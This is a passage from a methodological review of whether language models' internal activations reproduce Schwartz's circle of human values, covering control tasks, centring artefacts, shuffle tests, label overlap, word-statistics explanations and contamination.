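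A linear probe can easily get a high score on the sentences it was trained on. If each activation has 4,096 numbers and there are 400 training sentences, the probe has enough adjustable weights to separate the sentences perfectly under almost any labelling, including one decided by coin flips. Researchers therefore score probes on sentences left out of the training, but this doesn't help if the new sentences cover the same topics as the old ones.

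A control task measures how much of a probe's score comes from the probe's own flexibility. The researcher gives each topic an arbitrary label, say A for every sentence about nuclear power and B for every sentence about school uniforms, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Suppose the security probe is right on 90% of new sentences. If the control probe is right on 85%, the security score is weak evidence that the model represents security, because the probe learns meaningless labels almost as well. The same score is much stronger evidence if the control probe is right on only 55%.

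Control tasks don't remove confounds, which Dujmović and colleagues note are also a known problem for classifiers of this kind. A probe for security might instead detect mentions of police and locks, which do occur alongside security in the training texts. The researcher can check for this by testing the probe on sentences that express security without mentioning police or locks, such as one about a man who turns down a better job because his current one has a pension.

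### How centring creates opposites

Before centring, the similarities between value vectors tend to be positive, because all the vectors contain whatever the value-laden texts have in common. Pellert and colleagues describe the same problem with embeddings of questionnaire items, where general features of language make the embeddings of even contradictory sentences similar. In one of their embedding models, the correlations between items of a personality questionnaire spanned only 0.14, and subtracting the average embedding widened this range to 1.19.

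Centring can expose contrasts that the vectors' common part was hiding, but it also produces negative similarities by arithmetic alone. Suppose the vectors for stimulation, hedonism and security all have length 1. Stimulation and hedonism have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.8 with security, so no pair looks opposed. The table shows the similarities after the researcher subtracts the average of the three vectors, and after the same step on a set that also includes a vector for humility at right angles to the other three.

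| Pair | Before centring | Centred, three values | Centred, four values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation and hedonism | 0.90 | −0.13 | 0.53 |
| Stimulation and security | 0.80 | −0.66 | 0.16 |
| Hedonism and security | 0.80 | −0.66 | 0.16 |
| Humility and stimulation | 0 | – | −0.76 |
| Humility and hedonism | 0 | – | −0.76 |
| Humility and security | 0 | – | −0.64 |

With three values, stimulation and security become strongly opposed. Adding humility makes them mildly compatible again, even though the model and its texts for those two values have not changed. A negative similarity after centring therefore means that two values are less alike than is typical for the set of values the researcher chose.

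Some negative entries are unavoidable. Centred vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too. If there are n vectors, all of length L after centring, and their average pairwise cosine is c, then

0 = nL² + n(n − 1)L²c, and therefore c = −1/(n − 1).

With two values the result is always −1, so even honesty and loyalty would become perfect opposites. With three, the average is −0.5. (The average in the example is −0.48 because the three centred vectors differ slightly in length.) With 20 values it is only about −0.05, so centring doesn't force any particular pair far below zero. Strongly negative entries appear when the vectors differ mainly along a few dimensions, as they would on a circle, but they also appear when the vectors fall into two clusters for some unrelated reason.

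The presence of apparent opposites is therefore not evidence for Schwartz's theory, but which pairs of values are opposed can be. To assess that, the researcher needs a null model, which is a version of the data that lacks the structure in question and goes through the same steps. Pellert and colleagues used one for a different part of their analysis. They replaced the embeddings of the questionnaire items with random numbers 10,000 times and calculated how well the three items for each value agreed. The measure of agreement averaged −0.05 for random numbers and 0.77 for their best embedding model. This is good evidence that items for the same value resemble each other, but it does not show how the nineteen values are arranged.

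Researchers who study human values have argued about centring for years. The arithmetic is the same as for models, except that each respondent takes the place of one number in a vector. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) reports that, across five samples, between 76% and 100% of the correlations among the ten values were positive before centring. People's average ratings corresponded almost exactly to the largest source of variation in the data, which accounted for 27% to 46% of the total. Centring removes nearly all of this variation, and the maps are then rounder and fit the data better.

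Schwartz defends centring by arguing that people use rating scales differently and that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values. Borg and Bardi reply that a person who gives every value a low rating may care less about values, in which case centring discards real information. Centring can also change conclusions considerably. In a meta-analysis they cite, the importance of power correlated with agreeableness at −0.57 when researchers centred the ratings and at −0.25 when they did not. Hino and Imai (2008) discuss survey researchers who raise a similar objection to asking people to rank values, because moving one value up a ranking has to move another down, so the method itself creates negative relations.

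Borg and Bardi also looked for the circle in uncentred ratings. As they expected, the values formed a circle on a plane within the map once it had a third dimension to accommodate people's average ratings. The human circle therefore does not depend on centring, though centring makes it neater. Researchers can run the same check on language models by leaving the common part in, giving it its own dimension, and seeing whether the values still form a circle in the other two.

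### 190 pairs from 20 vectors

The 190 pairwise similarities among 20 values are not independent. Each value's vector contributes to 19 of them, so an unrepresentative set of texts for humility distorts 19 similarities at once. The similarities also constrain each other. If stimulation and achievement each have a cosine of 0.9 with hedonism, their cosine with each other cannot be below 0.62.

Standard significance tests ignore this dependence between pairs. Abootorabi and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for their highest rank correlation, 0.51, using a test that treats the 190 pairs as independent. Pellert and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.80 around their correlation of 0.74, which matches the textbook formula for 171 independent pairs. The correlations may well be real, but the evidence in both studies is weaker than these figures suggest.

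Shuffling the names of the values gives a fairer test. The researcher keeps the model's table of similarities as it is, assigns the 20 names to the vectors at random, and recalculates the correlation with the reference table. Repeating this thousands of times shows what scores to expect when the model's geometry is unrelated to the circle. Every shuffled table has the same numbers as the real one, including the negative ones, and the same dependencies among them, so a model gets credit for opposites only if they are in the right places.

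Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the formula for the resulting probability:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real order) / (1 + number of shuffles).

If 3 of 9,999 shuffles match or beat the real score, p is 0.0004. With 9,999 shuffles, p can't be lower than 0.0001, so this test can't support a claim that p is 10⁻¹³.

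The test also has to account for any search by the researcher. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to match the circle by luck. If the layers were independent, the chance that at least one would match is 81%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower, but reporting the best layer still inflates the score. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the search within every shuffle. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does the same, applying each shuffle to all layers at once and recording the highest score. *Steering Geometry* largely avoids the problem because it selects the layer that best separates value-laden from neutral answers, without using the circle.

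Such corrections can change a conclusion. Researchers had reported that different kinds of neural networks represent the world more similarly as they grow. Gröger and colleagues found that most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared when they compared it with shuffled data, but agreement about which items are each other's nearest neighbours remained. This is encouraging for research on values, since Schwartz's theory is about which values are next to each other. A researcher could measure what share of each value's two nearest vectors belong to its two neighbours on the circle. The share expected by chance is 2 in 19, or about 11%.

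Scoring higher than random shuffles shows only that the arrangement is not random. A model that just separated social values from personal ones would score higher than most shuffles without having anything like a circle. To test the order within the four higher-order groups, the researcher can shuffle names only inside each group, so that stimulation might swap with hedonism but never with tradition. If the real order still scores higher than nearly all of these shuffles, the match extends to the order within the groups.

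### Why maps look round

A flat map can suggest a circle where there is none. Suppose five curries differ only in how hot they are. Tasters rate neighbouring curries as 1 unit apart, curries two steps apart as 1.7 units, and all pairs further apart as 2 units, because they just call those pairs very different. On a straight line with neighbours 1 unit apart, the mildest and hottest curries would be 4 units apart. The ratings fit a curve much better. On five corners of a regular hexagon with sides of 1 unit, the distances are 1 between neighbours, 1.73 over two steps, 2 over three steps, and 1.73 between the first and the last. The scaling program will therefore bend the line into most of a circle.

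A model could produce the same picture by arranging values on a single scale from cautious to adventurous and treating all distant pairs as about equally different. A researcher can tell this arc from a real circle by checking the original table for the similarity between the values on either side of the gap. It should be high if the circle is real, because those values are neighbours in Schwartz's theory, and among the lowest if they are the two ends of a scale.

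Points that are all about equally far apart cause a different problem. Borg and Bardi point out that adding a large constant to every dissimilarity makes them all nearly equal, and that unfolding then places the values on a circle with the people clustered at its centre. The fit becomes almost perfect whatever the ratings were. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly equidistant. Drawing 20 such points exactly would take 19 dimensions, and a program that has to draw them on a plane will spread them over a roughly round area in a meaningless order.

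Procrustes analysis makes a chance match easier, especially when there are few points. Rotation and reflection don't count as differences, so four points can go round a circle in only three distinct orders. A random map of Schwartz's four higher-order groups will therefore have the correct order a third of the time. Ten values have 181,440 possible orders, and twenty have about 6 × 10¹⁶. Random points also fit the circle more closely when there are fewer of them. For n points scattered at random and fitted to an evenly spaced circle, the average R² is 1/(n − 1) with rotation and rescaling alone, and 1.5 times that if reflection is also allowed. With reflection, the expected R² is 0.50 for four points, 0.17 for ten and 0.08 for twenty.

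Han and colleagues measured such baselines in three models and got results close to these figures. When they shuffled the value labels, the average R² was between 0.46 and 0.56 for the four groups and about 0.17 for the ten values. Random directions gave somewhat higher results, with 0.53 to 0.56 for the groups and 0.23 to 0.25 for the values. An R² of 0.6 for the four groups is therefore barely above the result for random directions. For the ten values, only one of the three models clearly exceeded the random directions.

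### Texts with several labels

Real arguments often appeal to more than one value. An argument for more police on the streets may appeal to both personal safety and public order, so annotators will label it with both personal and societal security. The argument then contributes to both vectors, which makes them similar before the model has any influence on the result.

A simple example shows the size of this effect. Suppose a researcher averages the model's activations over 200 texts for each value, and two values share 60 of those texts. If we replace the activation for each text with an independent random vector of the same length, the cosine similarity between the two averages will still be about 60/200, or 0.3. Annotators mostly combine values that go together, so the overlap is greatest between neighbours on the circle and smallest between opposites. Averaging random vectors can therefore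 produce a similarity table that resembles the circle, with all its structure coming from the annotators' choices.

The 9,324 arguments behind *Steering Geometry* yielded 25,517 examples, so each argument appears under nearly three values on average. To test whether this overlap mattered, Abootorabi and colleagues built a new set that prioritized arguments with a single label, but they found enough of these for only about half of it. In their main 9-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation from simple averaging fell from 0.46 to 0.32, and in a second model it fell from 0.50 to 0.43. They argue that the different mix of texts explains part of the drop, since the model's unprocessed activations also matched the circle less well. That is possible, but averages of unprocessed activations are just as sensitive to overlap, so their decline doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.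 The remaining correlations are well above zero, though about half of the texts in the new set could still have several labels.

In the same study's other checks, the correlations stayed about as high when the researchers drew a new sample of examples and when a language model paraphrased every question and answer. The match therefore probably doesn't depend on particular examples or phrases. However, these checks don't test whether overlap creates the match, because a new sample from the same collection has much the same overlap, and paraphrasing an argument about policing doesn't change its topic.

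### Controls for a convincing study

No published method rules out all of these explanations at once, but most of the controls require little extra work because they reuse the same texts and code.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Run the same texts through an untrained network of the same design | The similarities come from the texts and not from anything the model learned |
| Replace each text's activation with a random vector but keep its labels | Shared labels produce the structure |
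| Use texts with one label each, on topics that occur equally often with every value | The model tracks subject matter or vocabulary |
| Report similarities before and after centring | Centring creates the opposition |
| Shuffle value names, repeating any search for the best layer, then shuffle within groups | The match is due to luck, selection or broad clusters |
| Compare the circle with a line and with separate clusters | A simpler arrangement fits equally well |
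| Apply the whole procedure to 20 concepts that nobody expects to form a circle, such as professions | The procedure makes anything look circular |

The controls with untrained networks and random vectors should come first, because they show how much of the score can be reached without a trained model. If a trained model reaches a correlation of 0.46 and random vectors reach 0.40, the model adds little. If random vectors reach only 0.05, label overlap is no longer a serious concern.

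Researchers also need to estimate how much a study's result would vary if someone repeated it. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* presents methods that treat the items in a similarity table as a random sample, so that conclusions extend to untested items. Schwartz's values are not a sample, since his theory names all of them, but the texts could easily have been different. The researcher should therefore draw new sets of texts many times and recompute the vectors and the score for each set. Each draw should keep all the examples made from one argument together, so that they don't count as independent evidence.

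## What text alone can produce

Controls like these can establish that a language model has a value circle, but they don't explain why training on text would produce one. One possible explanation is that people tend to mention neighbouring values in similar contexts and opposing values in different ones. A program that records which words occur near each other could then arrange values in a circle without representing anybody's goals. Researchers have worked out the mathematics of this explanation for a simpler circle, the months of the year.

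### How word counts put the months in a circle

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that the months formed a circle in calendar order in two very different systems. One was Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The other was a set of word embeddings that they computed from 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, using only counts of how often pairs of words occur within 16 words of each other.

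Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are, so the method compares them with chance. Let P(i) be the frequency of word i, and P(i, j) the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other. For unrelated words, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). The association between two words is

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)],

which is 0 if they meet as often as chance predicts, 1 if they meet three times as often, and −2 if they never meet. Word2vec, a widely used method for making word embeddings, in effect looks for vectors whose products reproduce this table of associations as closely as possible. The geometry of the embeddings therefore follows from the table.

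The derivation's one assumption is that the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, counting the shorter way round. March and May should then be as strongly associated as November and January. This is nearly true in Wikipedia, where the association falls roughly exponentially with distance.

We number the months from 0 to 11, give month i the angle θᵢ = 30° × i, and write C(d) for the association between months d steps apart. Each row of the table is then the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant.

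The coordinates of the word vectors come from the table's principal components. Each component is a pattern of twelve numbers, one per month, that stays the same apart from a constant factor when we multiply it by the table. Consider the pattern that gives month i the number cos θᵢ. Multiplying it by the table means adding up the numbers of all the months, each weighted by its association with month i. The months d steps before and d steps after month i have the same weight, so together they contribute

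C(d) × [cos(θᵢ − 30°d) + cos(θᵢ + 30°d)] = 2C(d) cos(30°d) × cos θᵢ.

For every distance, the contribution is a constant times cos θᵢ. Adding the contributions for distances 1 to 5, the month itself, and the month half a year away gives λ cos θᵢ, where

λ = C(0) + 2[C(1) cos 30° + C(2) cos 60° + … + C(5) cos 150°] − C(6).

The cosine pattern is therefore a principal component. The same argument works for the sine pattern, with the same λ. Using the two patterns as coordinates puts month i at

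√(λ/6) × (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ),

which is a point on a circle, at that month's angle.

The remaining components are faster waves, which repeat two or more times a year, and a constant pattern that mean-centring removes. If the association between months falls smoothly with distance, the yearly wave is the strongest. As an invented example, suppose a month's association with itself is 6 and the association falls by 1 for each month of distance, reaching 0 at six months. Then λ is 14.9 for the yearly wave, and the circle accounts for 83% of the variation among the centred vectors. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the twice-yearly wave is also visible, and it bends the circle into a saddle in three dimensions.

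Two complications with the calendar will matter for values. The first is that "May" is also a verb, which distorts its position in the word embeddings, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the map's axes. The same distortion appeared in Gemma when the input was the word alone, but it faded through the layers when the input was the sentence "The month of the year is May." The second is that a sequence with two ends also bends into a curve, as the curry ratings did. The years from 1700 to 2020 form an open loop, with kinks at the two world wars, where the many articles about the fighting disturb the pattern.

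### The circle without its direct evidence

Karkada and colleagues then set every association between two months in the table to 0, as though months occurred together no more often than chance predicts. These associations seem to produce the circle. Yet in embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors were close to the erased associations.

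Their explanation is that a hidden variable, the time of year, affects a large part of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In their model, each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is highest at the word's peak and lowest half a year away. Averaged over the year, the association between any two seasonal words depends only on the gap between their peaks. The whole seasonal vocabulary therefore forms one large circulant table, and the strength of its yearly wave grows with the number of words. Erasing the months' associations with each other changes only 12 × 12 entries, which makes little difference to a table with thousands of rows.

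To test this, the researchers built embeddings from just the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with no direct associations between months. The ten words were enough to restore the order of the months. When the researchers replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the order was lost.

A value circle could arise in the same way. Few texts discuss security and stimulation as values, but many mention mortgages, helmets, nightclubs or skydiving. If people's concerns affect which of these words they use together, a program could learn how security relates to stimulation even from texts that never mention both.

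Sceptics can point out that a table of word counts cannot reason, yet it yields a circle of values much like the one in Gemma. The circle is weak evidence of understanding because a system without understanding can produce it.

People who see the structure as evidence of understanding can reply that the hidden variable is real. Winter does affect when people ski, and the method recovered the order of the months from such traces after the researchers had erased the direct evidence. Karkada and colleagues note that language models trained only on text also arrange colours in a wheel, which they call "a form of perceptual grounding". They also cite research in which models use such geometry to add numbers or decide where to break a line. A model can therefore use a circle that comes from word statistics in its calculations, but separate experiments are needed to show that it does so for values.

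The two sides disagree more about what the hidden variable would be for values than about the mathematics, which is the same either way. The variable might be human motivation, which leads people to write about some things together, or it might be subject matter, since crime news and travel news use different words whatever their writers care about.

### Trees and rectangles

Text can also produce a roughly circular map of values without any underlying cycle. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) studies hierarchies from WordNet, a database that links general concepts, such as "bird", to more specific ones, such as "owl". Nava and Wyart found that words closer together in a hierarchy tend to occur together more often, and proved from this that the main components of the word vectors separate large branches first and smaller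 ones later. In a small hierarchy of organisms, one component separated plants from animals, and the next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees. Gemma's word vectors had the same structure. Nava and Wyart conclude that this structure "need not reflect a hierarchy-specific functional mechanism".

Schwartz's values also form a hierarchy, with nineteen values in four groups. If word statistics reflected only this hierarchy, a flat map could still show four clusters around a centre, which would be easy to mistake for a circle. The distances between groups would differ, though. In a hierarchy that first divides social from personal values, conservation is equally far from self-enhancement and openness to change, whereas on Schwartz's circle it is next to self-enhancement and opposite openness to change.

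In many word embeddings, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains this analogy by assuming that words have yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and that each attribute independently affects which words occur nearby. Four words that cover every combination of two attributes then lie at the corners of a parallelogram. Like the circle of months, such analogies survive when researchers remove the word pairs that exemplify them.

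Schwartz's four groups also combine two contrasts.

| | Personal concerns | Social concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Openness to change | Self-transcendence |
| Self-protection | Self-enhancement | Conservation |

In the model of Korchinski and colleagues, the four groups of values fall at the corners of a parallelogram, in exactly Schwartz's order, if two contrasts affect word use independently. People would only need to use somewhat different words for themselves and for others, and for growth and for protection. The right order of the four groups is therefore weak evidence that a language model has learned anything specific to Schwartz's theory. The order of the values within each group is more informative, because the two contrasts alone do not determine it.

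### Do value words behave like months?

Karkada and colleagues tested their assumption on months and years and looked at the geography of the American states, but they did not study values. Value words differ from months in ways that could break the pattern. "Power" often refers to electricity, and "security" can mean a share or a bond. Writers also often contrast opposites, so "freedom" and "security" may frequently appear together because they conflict. Uneven spacing is probably a smaller problem, because the American states are unevenly spaced too, and the main components of their word vectors still varied gradually from one region to the next.

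In *A new archival approach to the study of values and value behavior* (2008), Bardi, Calogero and Mullen chose three words for each of Schwartz's ten original values and searched American newspapers from 1900 to 2000 for them. Words for the same value occurred together more often than words for different values, and the results agreed with people's own reports of their values. This is good evidence that each value has a recognisable vocabulary, but weaker evidence about the order of the values, which depends on how words for different values relate to each other.

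Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues, in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (2020), used a much larger list of 1,068 words. They applied it to fiction, blogs, essays and Facebook updates by more than 180,000 people, and measured how often each text used words for each value, relative to its use of value words overall. They assigned each word to only one value, so shared labels could not make two values look similar, as they can in *Steering Geometry*. Both of Schwartz's main oppositions appeared in every collection they mapped.

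The rest of the circle was less stable. In three of five collections, self-enhancement was closer to conservation than to openness, and in three of five, conservation was closer to self-enhancement than to self-transcendence. These results differ from survey data in distance, since each group was compared with its two neighbours on the circle. Some individual values were more clearly out of place. Power and achievement shifted towards the centre in Facebook updates and personal blogs, as universalism and hedonism did in fiction. *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2022) adds that universalism tended to merge with the conservation values in these maps, and that hedonism was close to benevolence, which the theory places on the far side of the circle.

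Fischer and colleagues applied the same dictionary to stories by three groups of 106 to 152 people. Two groups wrote about important experiences in their lives, and the third wrote stories in response to ambiguous material. The values did not form the predicted circle, although a broad division between personal and social values was recognisable. The samples were small and the stories short, so some of the disorder is probably noise. Some may also arise because each story describes a particular event. If someone pursues achievement at work and benevolence at home, a story about an exam will show only the achievement.

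Studies that start from words rather than Schwartz's categories disagree even more. Ponizovskiy and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Christen and colleagues analysed several thousand English and German value terms and found a structure unlike that of any existing theory. But Ponizovskiy and colleagues also argue that the structures from such studies broadly agree with Schwartz's four groups.

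Word counts thus recover the main oppositions fairly reliably but the finer order poorly. Text may still contain the finer order, because counting is a crude method. The dictionary counts "safe" and "dangerous" equally as evidence of concern with security, regardless of the rest of the sentence. A more direct test would calculate the association M for words from the dictionary, average it for each pair of values, and check whether the average falls as the distance between the values on the circle increases. Researchers could then erase the associations between value words, as Karkada and colleagues did with the names of months, to see whether the rest of the vocabulary restores the order.

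### A questionnaire without respondents

Pellert and colleagues' analysis of the PVQ-RR items shows that whole sentences carry more information than lists of words. Their method, SQuID (Survey and Questionnaire Item Embeddings Differentials), averages the three centred embeddings for each value and compares the averages. Without any respondents, it produced similarities that correlated at 0.74 with the human ones, accounting for 55% of the variance.

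Pellert and colleagues also drew a map from these similarities and rotated it to fit the human map. They compared five embedding models using the coefficient of congruence, which Schwartz and Cieciuch had used to compare cultures.

| Embedding model | First dimension | Second dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Gemini embedding | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| KaLM | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Jina v3 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
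| mpnet-personality | 0.53 | 0.26 |

The correlation of 0.74 comes from Linq-Embed-Mistral, the most successful of the five models. Pellert and colleagues included it because it was the best open model on a general test of sentence similarity, so its success here is unlikely to be pure luck. Special training on personality questionnaires evidently did not help the last model in the table with values.

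Every cultural group exceeded 0.90 on the first dimension, and all but three reached 0.85 on the second. Even the best embedding model falls short of both figures, so its map differs from the pooled human map more than almost any culture's map does. For example, stimulation is closer to hedonism in the model's map than in people's answers.

The three items that measure humility agree poorly in the human data, with an average reliability of 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the embeddings from Linq-Embed-Mistral, their reliability was 0.46, the lowest of the nineteen values. People may answer these items inconsistently partly because the three sentences describe rather different things.

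The 55% doesn't measure how much of the human circle comes from language, because Schwartz and his colleagues wrote the items to express particular motives. The wording would reflect the theory even if respondents consulted only their motives. The other 45% is equally ambiguous. Pellert and colleagues suggest that it could come from real differences between meaning and self-assessment, noise in people's answers, or biases in the models' training data.

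### When answers follow from the wording

Some psychologists argue that people's answers to questionnaires depend heavily on wording. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, call this the semantic theory of survey response. Anyone who strongly agrees that today is Monday will also agree that tomorrow is Tuesday. Similarly, an employee who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably agree with "I do not want to quit this job". The correlation between the two answers may reflect the sentences more than job satisfaction.

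Arnulf and colleagues measured the similarity of survey items with two older text-analysis programs. One program learned word meanings from newspapers, business magazines and press releases, and the other looked them up in WordNet. The researchers then tested how well these similarities predicted the correlations between people's answers.

| Survey and respondents | Variance predicted by wording | With scale membership added |
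|---|---|---|
| Leadership, 1,649 people at a financial company | 79% | 86% |
| Leadership and motivation, 255 people at a research agency | 53% | 68% |
| Leadership and job attitudes, 981 people in the Norwegian armed forces | 47% | 87% |
| Personality, 5,332 business students | 0.4% | – |

The study's summary gives a range of 60–86% for the workplace surveys, but the higher figures depend on more than the wording of the items. For these, Arnulf and colleagues also told the statistical model which scale each item belonged to, such as "work effort" or "intention to quit". The programs also could not recognise negation, and rated "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar. For items about passive or absent managers, the researchers therefore used leadership theory to decide in advance which correlations should be negative. They were right about 255 of the 264 negative correlations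 in the first survey, but those predictions came from the theory rather than the programs. Opposition is central to the value circle, so deciding in advance which values oppose each other would assume much of what researchers want to test.

Arnulf and colleagues had expected the personality test to behave differently because such tests often avoid near-synonyms. For example, a test might measure extraversion with questions about parties, talkativeness and energy, which don't imply each other. The 0.4% result may also have been partly due to weak programs. Pellert and colleagues describe newer embedding models that predict correlations between personality items reasonably well after training on such data, so the 0.4% is not a general limit on how much wording can reveal about personality questionnaires.

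The PVQ-RR seems closer to the workplace surveys, because each value has only three items, all meant to express the same goal. If people answer partly according to what the sentences mean, the human circle that researchers use as a benchmark partly reflects how those meanings are related. A language model can then match the circle because it has learned the same relations from text. Motives probably contribute to the human circle too, as the reaction-time experiments of Pakizeh and colleagues suggest.

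A model's match with the benchmark becomes more informative after researchers remove what wording explains. They need three tables of similarities, from the model's internal value directions, the human answers and the embeddings of the items. If r(m, h), r(m, w) and r(w, h) are the correlations between the model, human and wording tables, then the correlation between model and humans with wording held constant is

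[r(m, h) − r(m, w) × r(w, h)] / √{[1 − r(m, w)²] × [1 − r(w, h)²]}.

Suppose a model correlates at 0.60 with the human data and at 0.70 with the wording. Since the wording correlates at 0.74 with the human data, the corrected correlation is only 0.17, and the model's match with the human data would mostly reflect the wording of the questionnaire. If the model instead correlated at 0.30 with the wording and still at 0.60 with the human data, the corrected correlation would be 0.59. That would suggest that the model had learned something about people's priorities that is not evident from the items alone. It would not show where the model learned this, because other texts may also describe which priorities go together.

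Researchers could also compare models with human data that depend less on sentences. Fischer and colleagues cite studies that found Schwartz's two main dimensions using reaction times and neuroscience methods, and others that measured values using pictures. Participants still bring their knowledge of language to these tasks, but it is harder for them to answer one item by comparing its wording with another's.

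### Memorising the theory

Schwartz's diagram, lists of values and questionnaires are available online, so they are probably in language models' training data. A model could have memorised the wording of the questionnaire items, which value each item measures, or the circular arrangement of the values. Memorising the wording matters least for the geometry, since someone can recite 57 sentences without knowing how they relate. Memorising the circle is a much more serious problem because the circle is the result researchers are looking for.

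*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) looked for signs that models had already learned four questionnaires. The signs were stronger for the PVQ-40, a 40-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, and for a common personality inventory than for questionnaires on moral foundations and on dark personality traits. The first two are also more widely cited, with about 7,100 and 12,600 citations, compared with 4,200 and 3,400 for the others. Four questionnaires are too few to show that fame is the cause, but the pattern is what one would expect if models learn questionnaires from the web.

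Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that their embedding models' training data may have included the PVQ-RR. They doubt that this is a crucial problem, because nothing in the input hinted that they wanted to reconstruct the value circle, and because their best model is fairly small and does well on many other tasks. The first reason is not very convincing. An embedding reflects what a model learned in training, so a memorised link between two items could affect their similarity even without a hint.

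Texts about the theory could even create a circle through the mechanism that Karkada and colleagues describe. Textbooks and articles usually list the values in order around the circle, with stimulation next to hedonism and hedonism next to achievement. Each list strengthens the associations between neighbours, so a model trained on enough of them would learn word statistics that depend on distance along the circle, even if value words in the rest of its training data had no such pattern.

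Testing models on new sentences from people who have never seen the questionnaire would reduce the influence of memorised items. It would do less to reduce the influence of a memorised theory, because a model might classify a new sentence as being about security and then draw on descriptions of that value in its training data. Irregularities in the human data, such as the position of societal security inside the ring, offer a better clue. If a model reproduced this displacement, it probably would not have learned its circle from the diagram alone, though it could have learned it from the human results, which are also online.

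The cleanest test would train word embeddings only on text from before 1980, which is older than Schwartz's theory. Many of the newspapers that Bardi, Calogero and Mullen searched would qualify, and word embeddings take little compute. If the embeddings arranged the values in Schwartz's circular order, that order would have to come from ordinary language.

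## Value directions found inside language models

A word embedding gives each word one fixed position, but a language model's activations depend on all the text it has processed, so they could reflect that a text is about security even if it never uses the word. Researchers have computed directions for values from these activations and compared them with the structures that psychologists find in people. The directions reproduce some broad groupings of values, but there is much weaker evidence that they reproduce the finer order of the values or the oppositions between them.

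### Directions from a model's own answers

A chatbot may express a value because it fits the user's question or because it has been instructed to. Most models will give ambitious advice to a user who wants a raise, and a model instructed to prioritise achievement will probably give more of it. Han and colleagues call these intrinsic and prompted expression, and computed a separate direction for each.

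The researchers took 26,334 opening questions related to Schwartz's ten values from real conversations with chatbots. Three instruction-tuned models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters answered them, once without any instruction about values and once with an instruction to prioritise a particular value, worded in one of 500 ways chosen at random. GPT-4o-mini then judged which answers expressed the value, and agreed with human annotators on 91.5% of a sample of 300. For each value, the researchers averaged the activations over all the words of each answer, then took the difference between the average for answers that expressed the value and the average for those that didn't.

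The answers on the two sides of this subtraction often respond to different questions. In one example for achievement, the answer that expresses the value advises a user on how to increase their salary, while the answer that does not express it tells another user how to stop measuring their self-worth by productivity. Averaging over thousands of questions removes the quirks of individual questions, but not a topic that keeps appearing with a value throughout the collection, as careers probably do with achievement.

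### The shared part and the remainder

The intrinsic and prompted directions for a value partly overlap. Han and colleagues separated out the shared part using singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular axes that best describe a set of vectors. Suppose the intrinsic direction for security is (3, 1) and the prompted one is (3, −1). The first axis is the shared axis, which runs along (1, 0), where both directions have a component of 3. The second runs along (0, 1), where their components have opposite signs, and contains the difference between the two kinds of expression.

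The researchers then mapped the ten shared axes from a middle layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model. Two dimensions accounted for 72.5% of the variation among the axes. Ten unrelated directions would spread their variation almost evenly over nine dimensions, so two would account for only about 22%. The shared axes therefore differ mainly along two dimensions, but they don't necessarily form a circle, since any two strong contrasts, such as personal against social concerns, would also produce a mostly two-dimensional map.

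The values on the map clustered roughly by Schwartz's four higher-order groups. Han and colleagues used Procrustes analysis to fit the groups to Schwartz's circle and got an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, only slightly higher than random directions give. The ten separate values matched the circle less well. Han and colleagues report that this weaker match was still statistically significant, but the comparison with random directions makes this doubtful for two of the three models.

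The difference axes did not form a circle. They are a useful control because they come from the same answers and labels, so the procedure evidently does not turn every set of ten vectors into a circle. The control is not very demanding, though. The second axis contains whatever the first leaves over, so it is more sensitive to noise, and much of what is left over is the same for every value. When the researchers subtracted each intrinsic direction from its prompted counterpart, the ten results had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.476. Han and colleagues attribute this common part to following instructions in general. As support, they report that adding it also made a model follow instructions about grammatical gender in translations more closely.

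The researchers also looked for individual neurons, the model's smallest computing units, that contribute to the shared axes. Amplifying these neurons raised scores on Schwartz's questionnaire by 1.44 points on average, compared with 0.39 for neurons specific to intrinsic expression and 0.86 for those specific to prompted expression. Some had a recognisable subject, such as institutional risk and safety for the value of security. But automated descriptions showed an identifiable connection with values for only 5% to 9% of the neurons, depending on how strictly the researchers selected them. The shared axes apparently draw on many neurons whose role nobody can yet describe.

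### Steering in five languages

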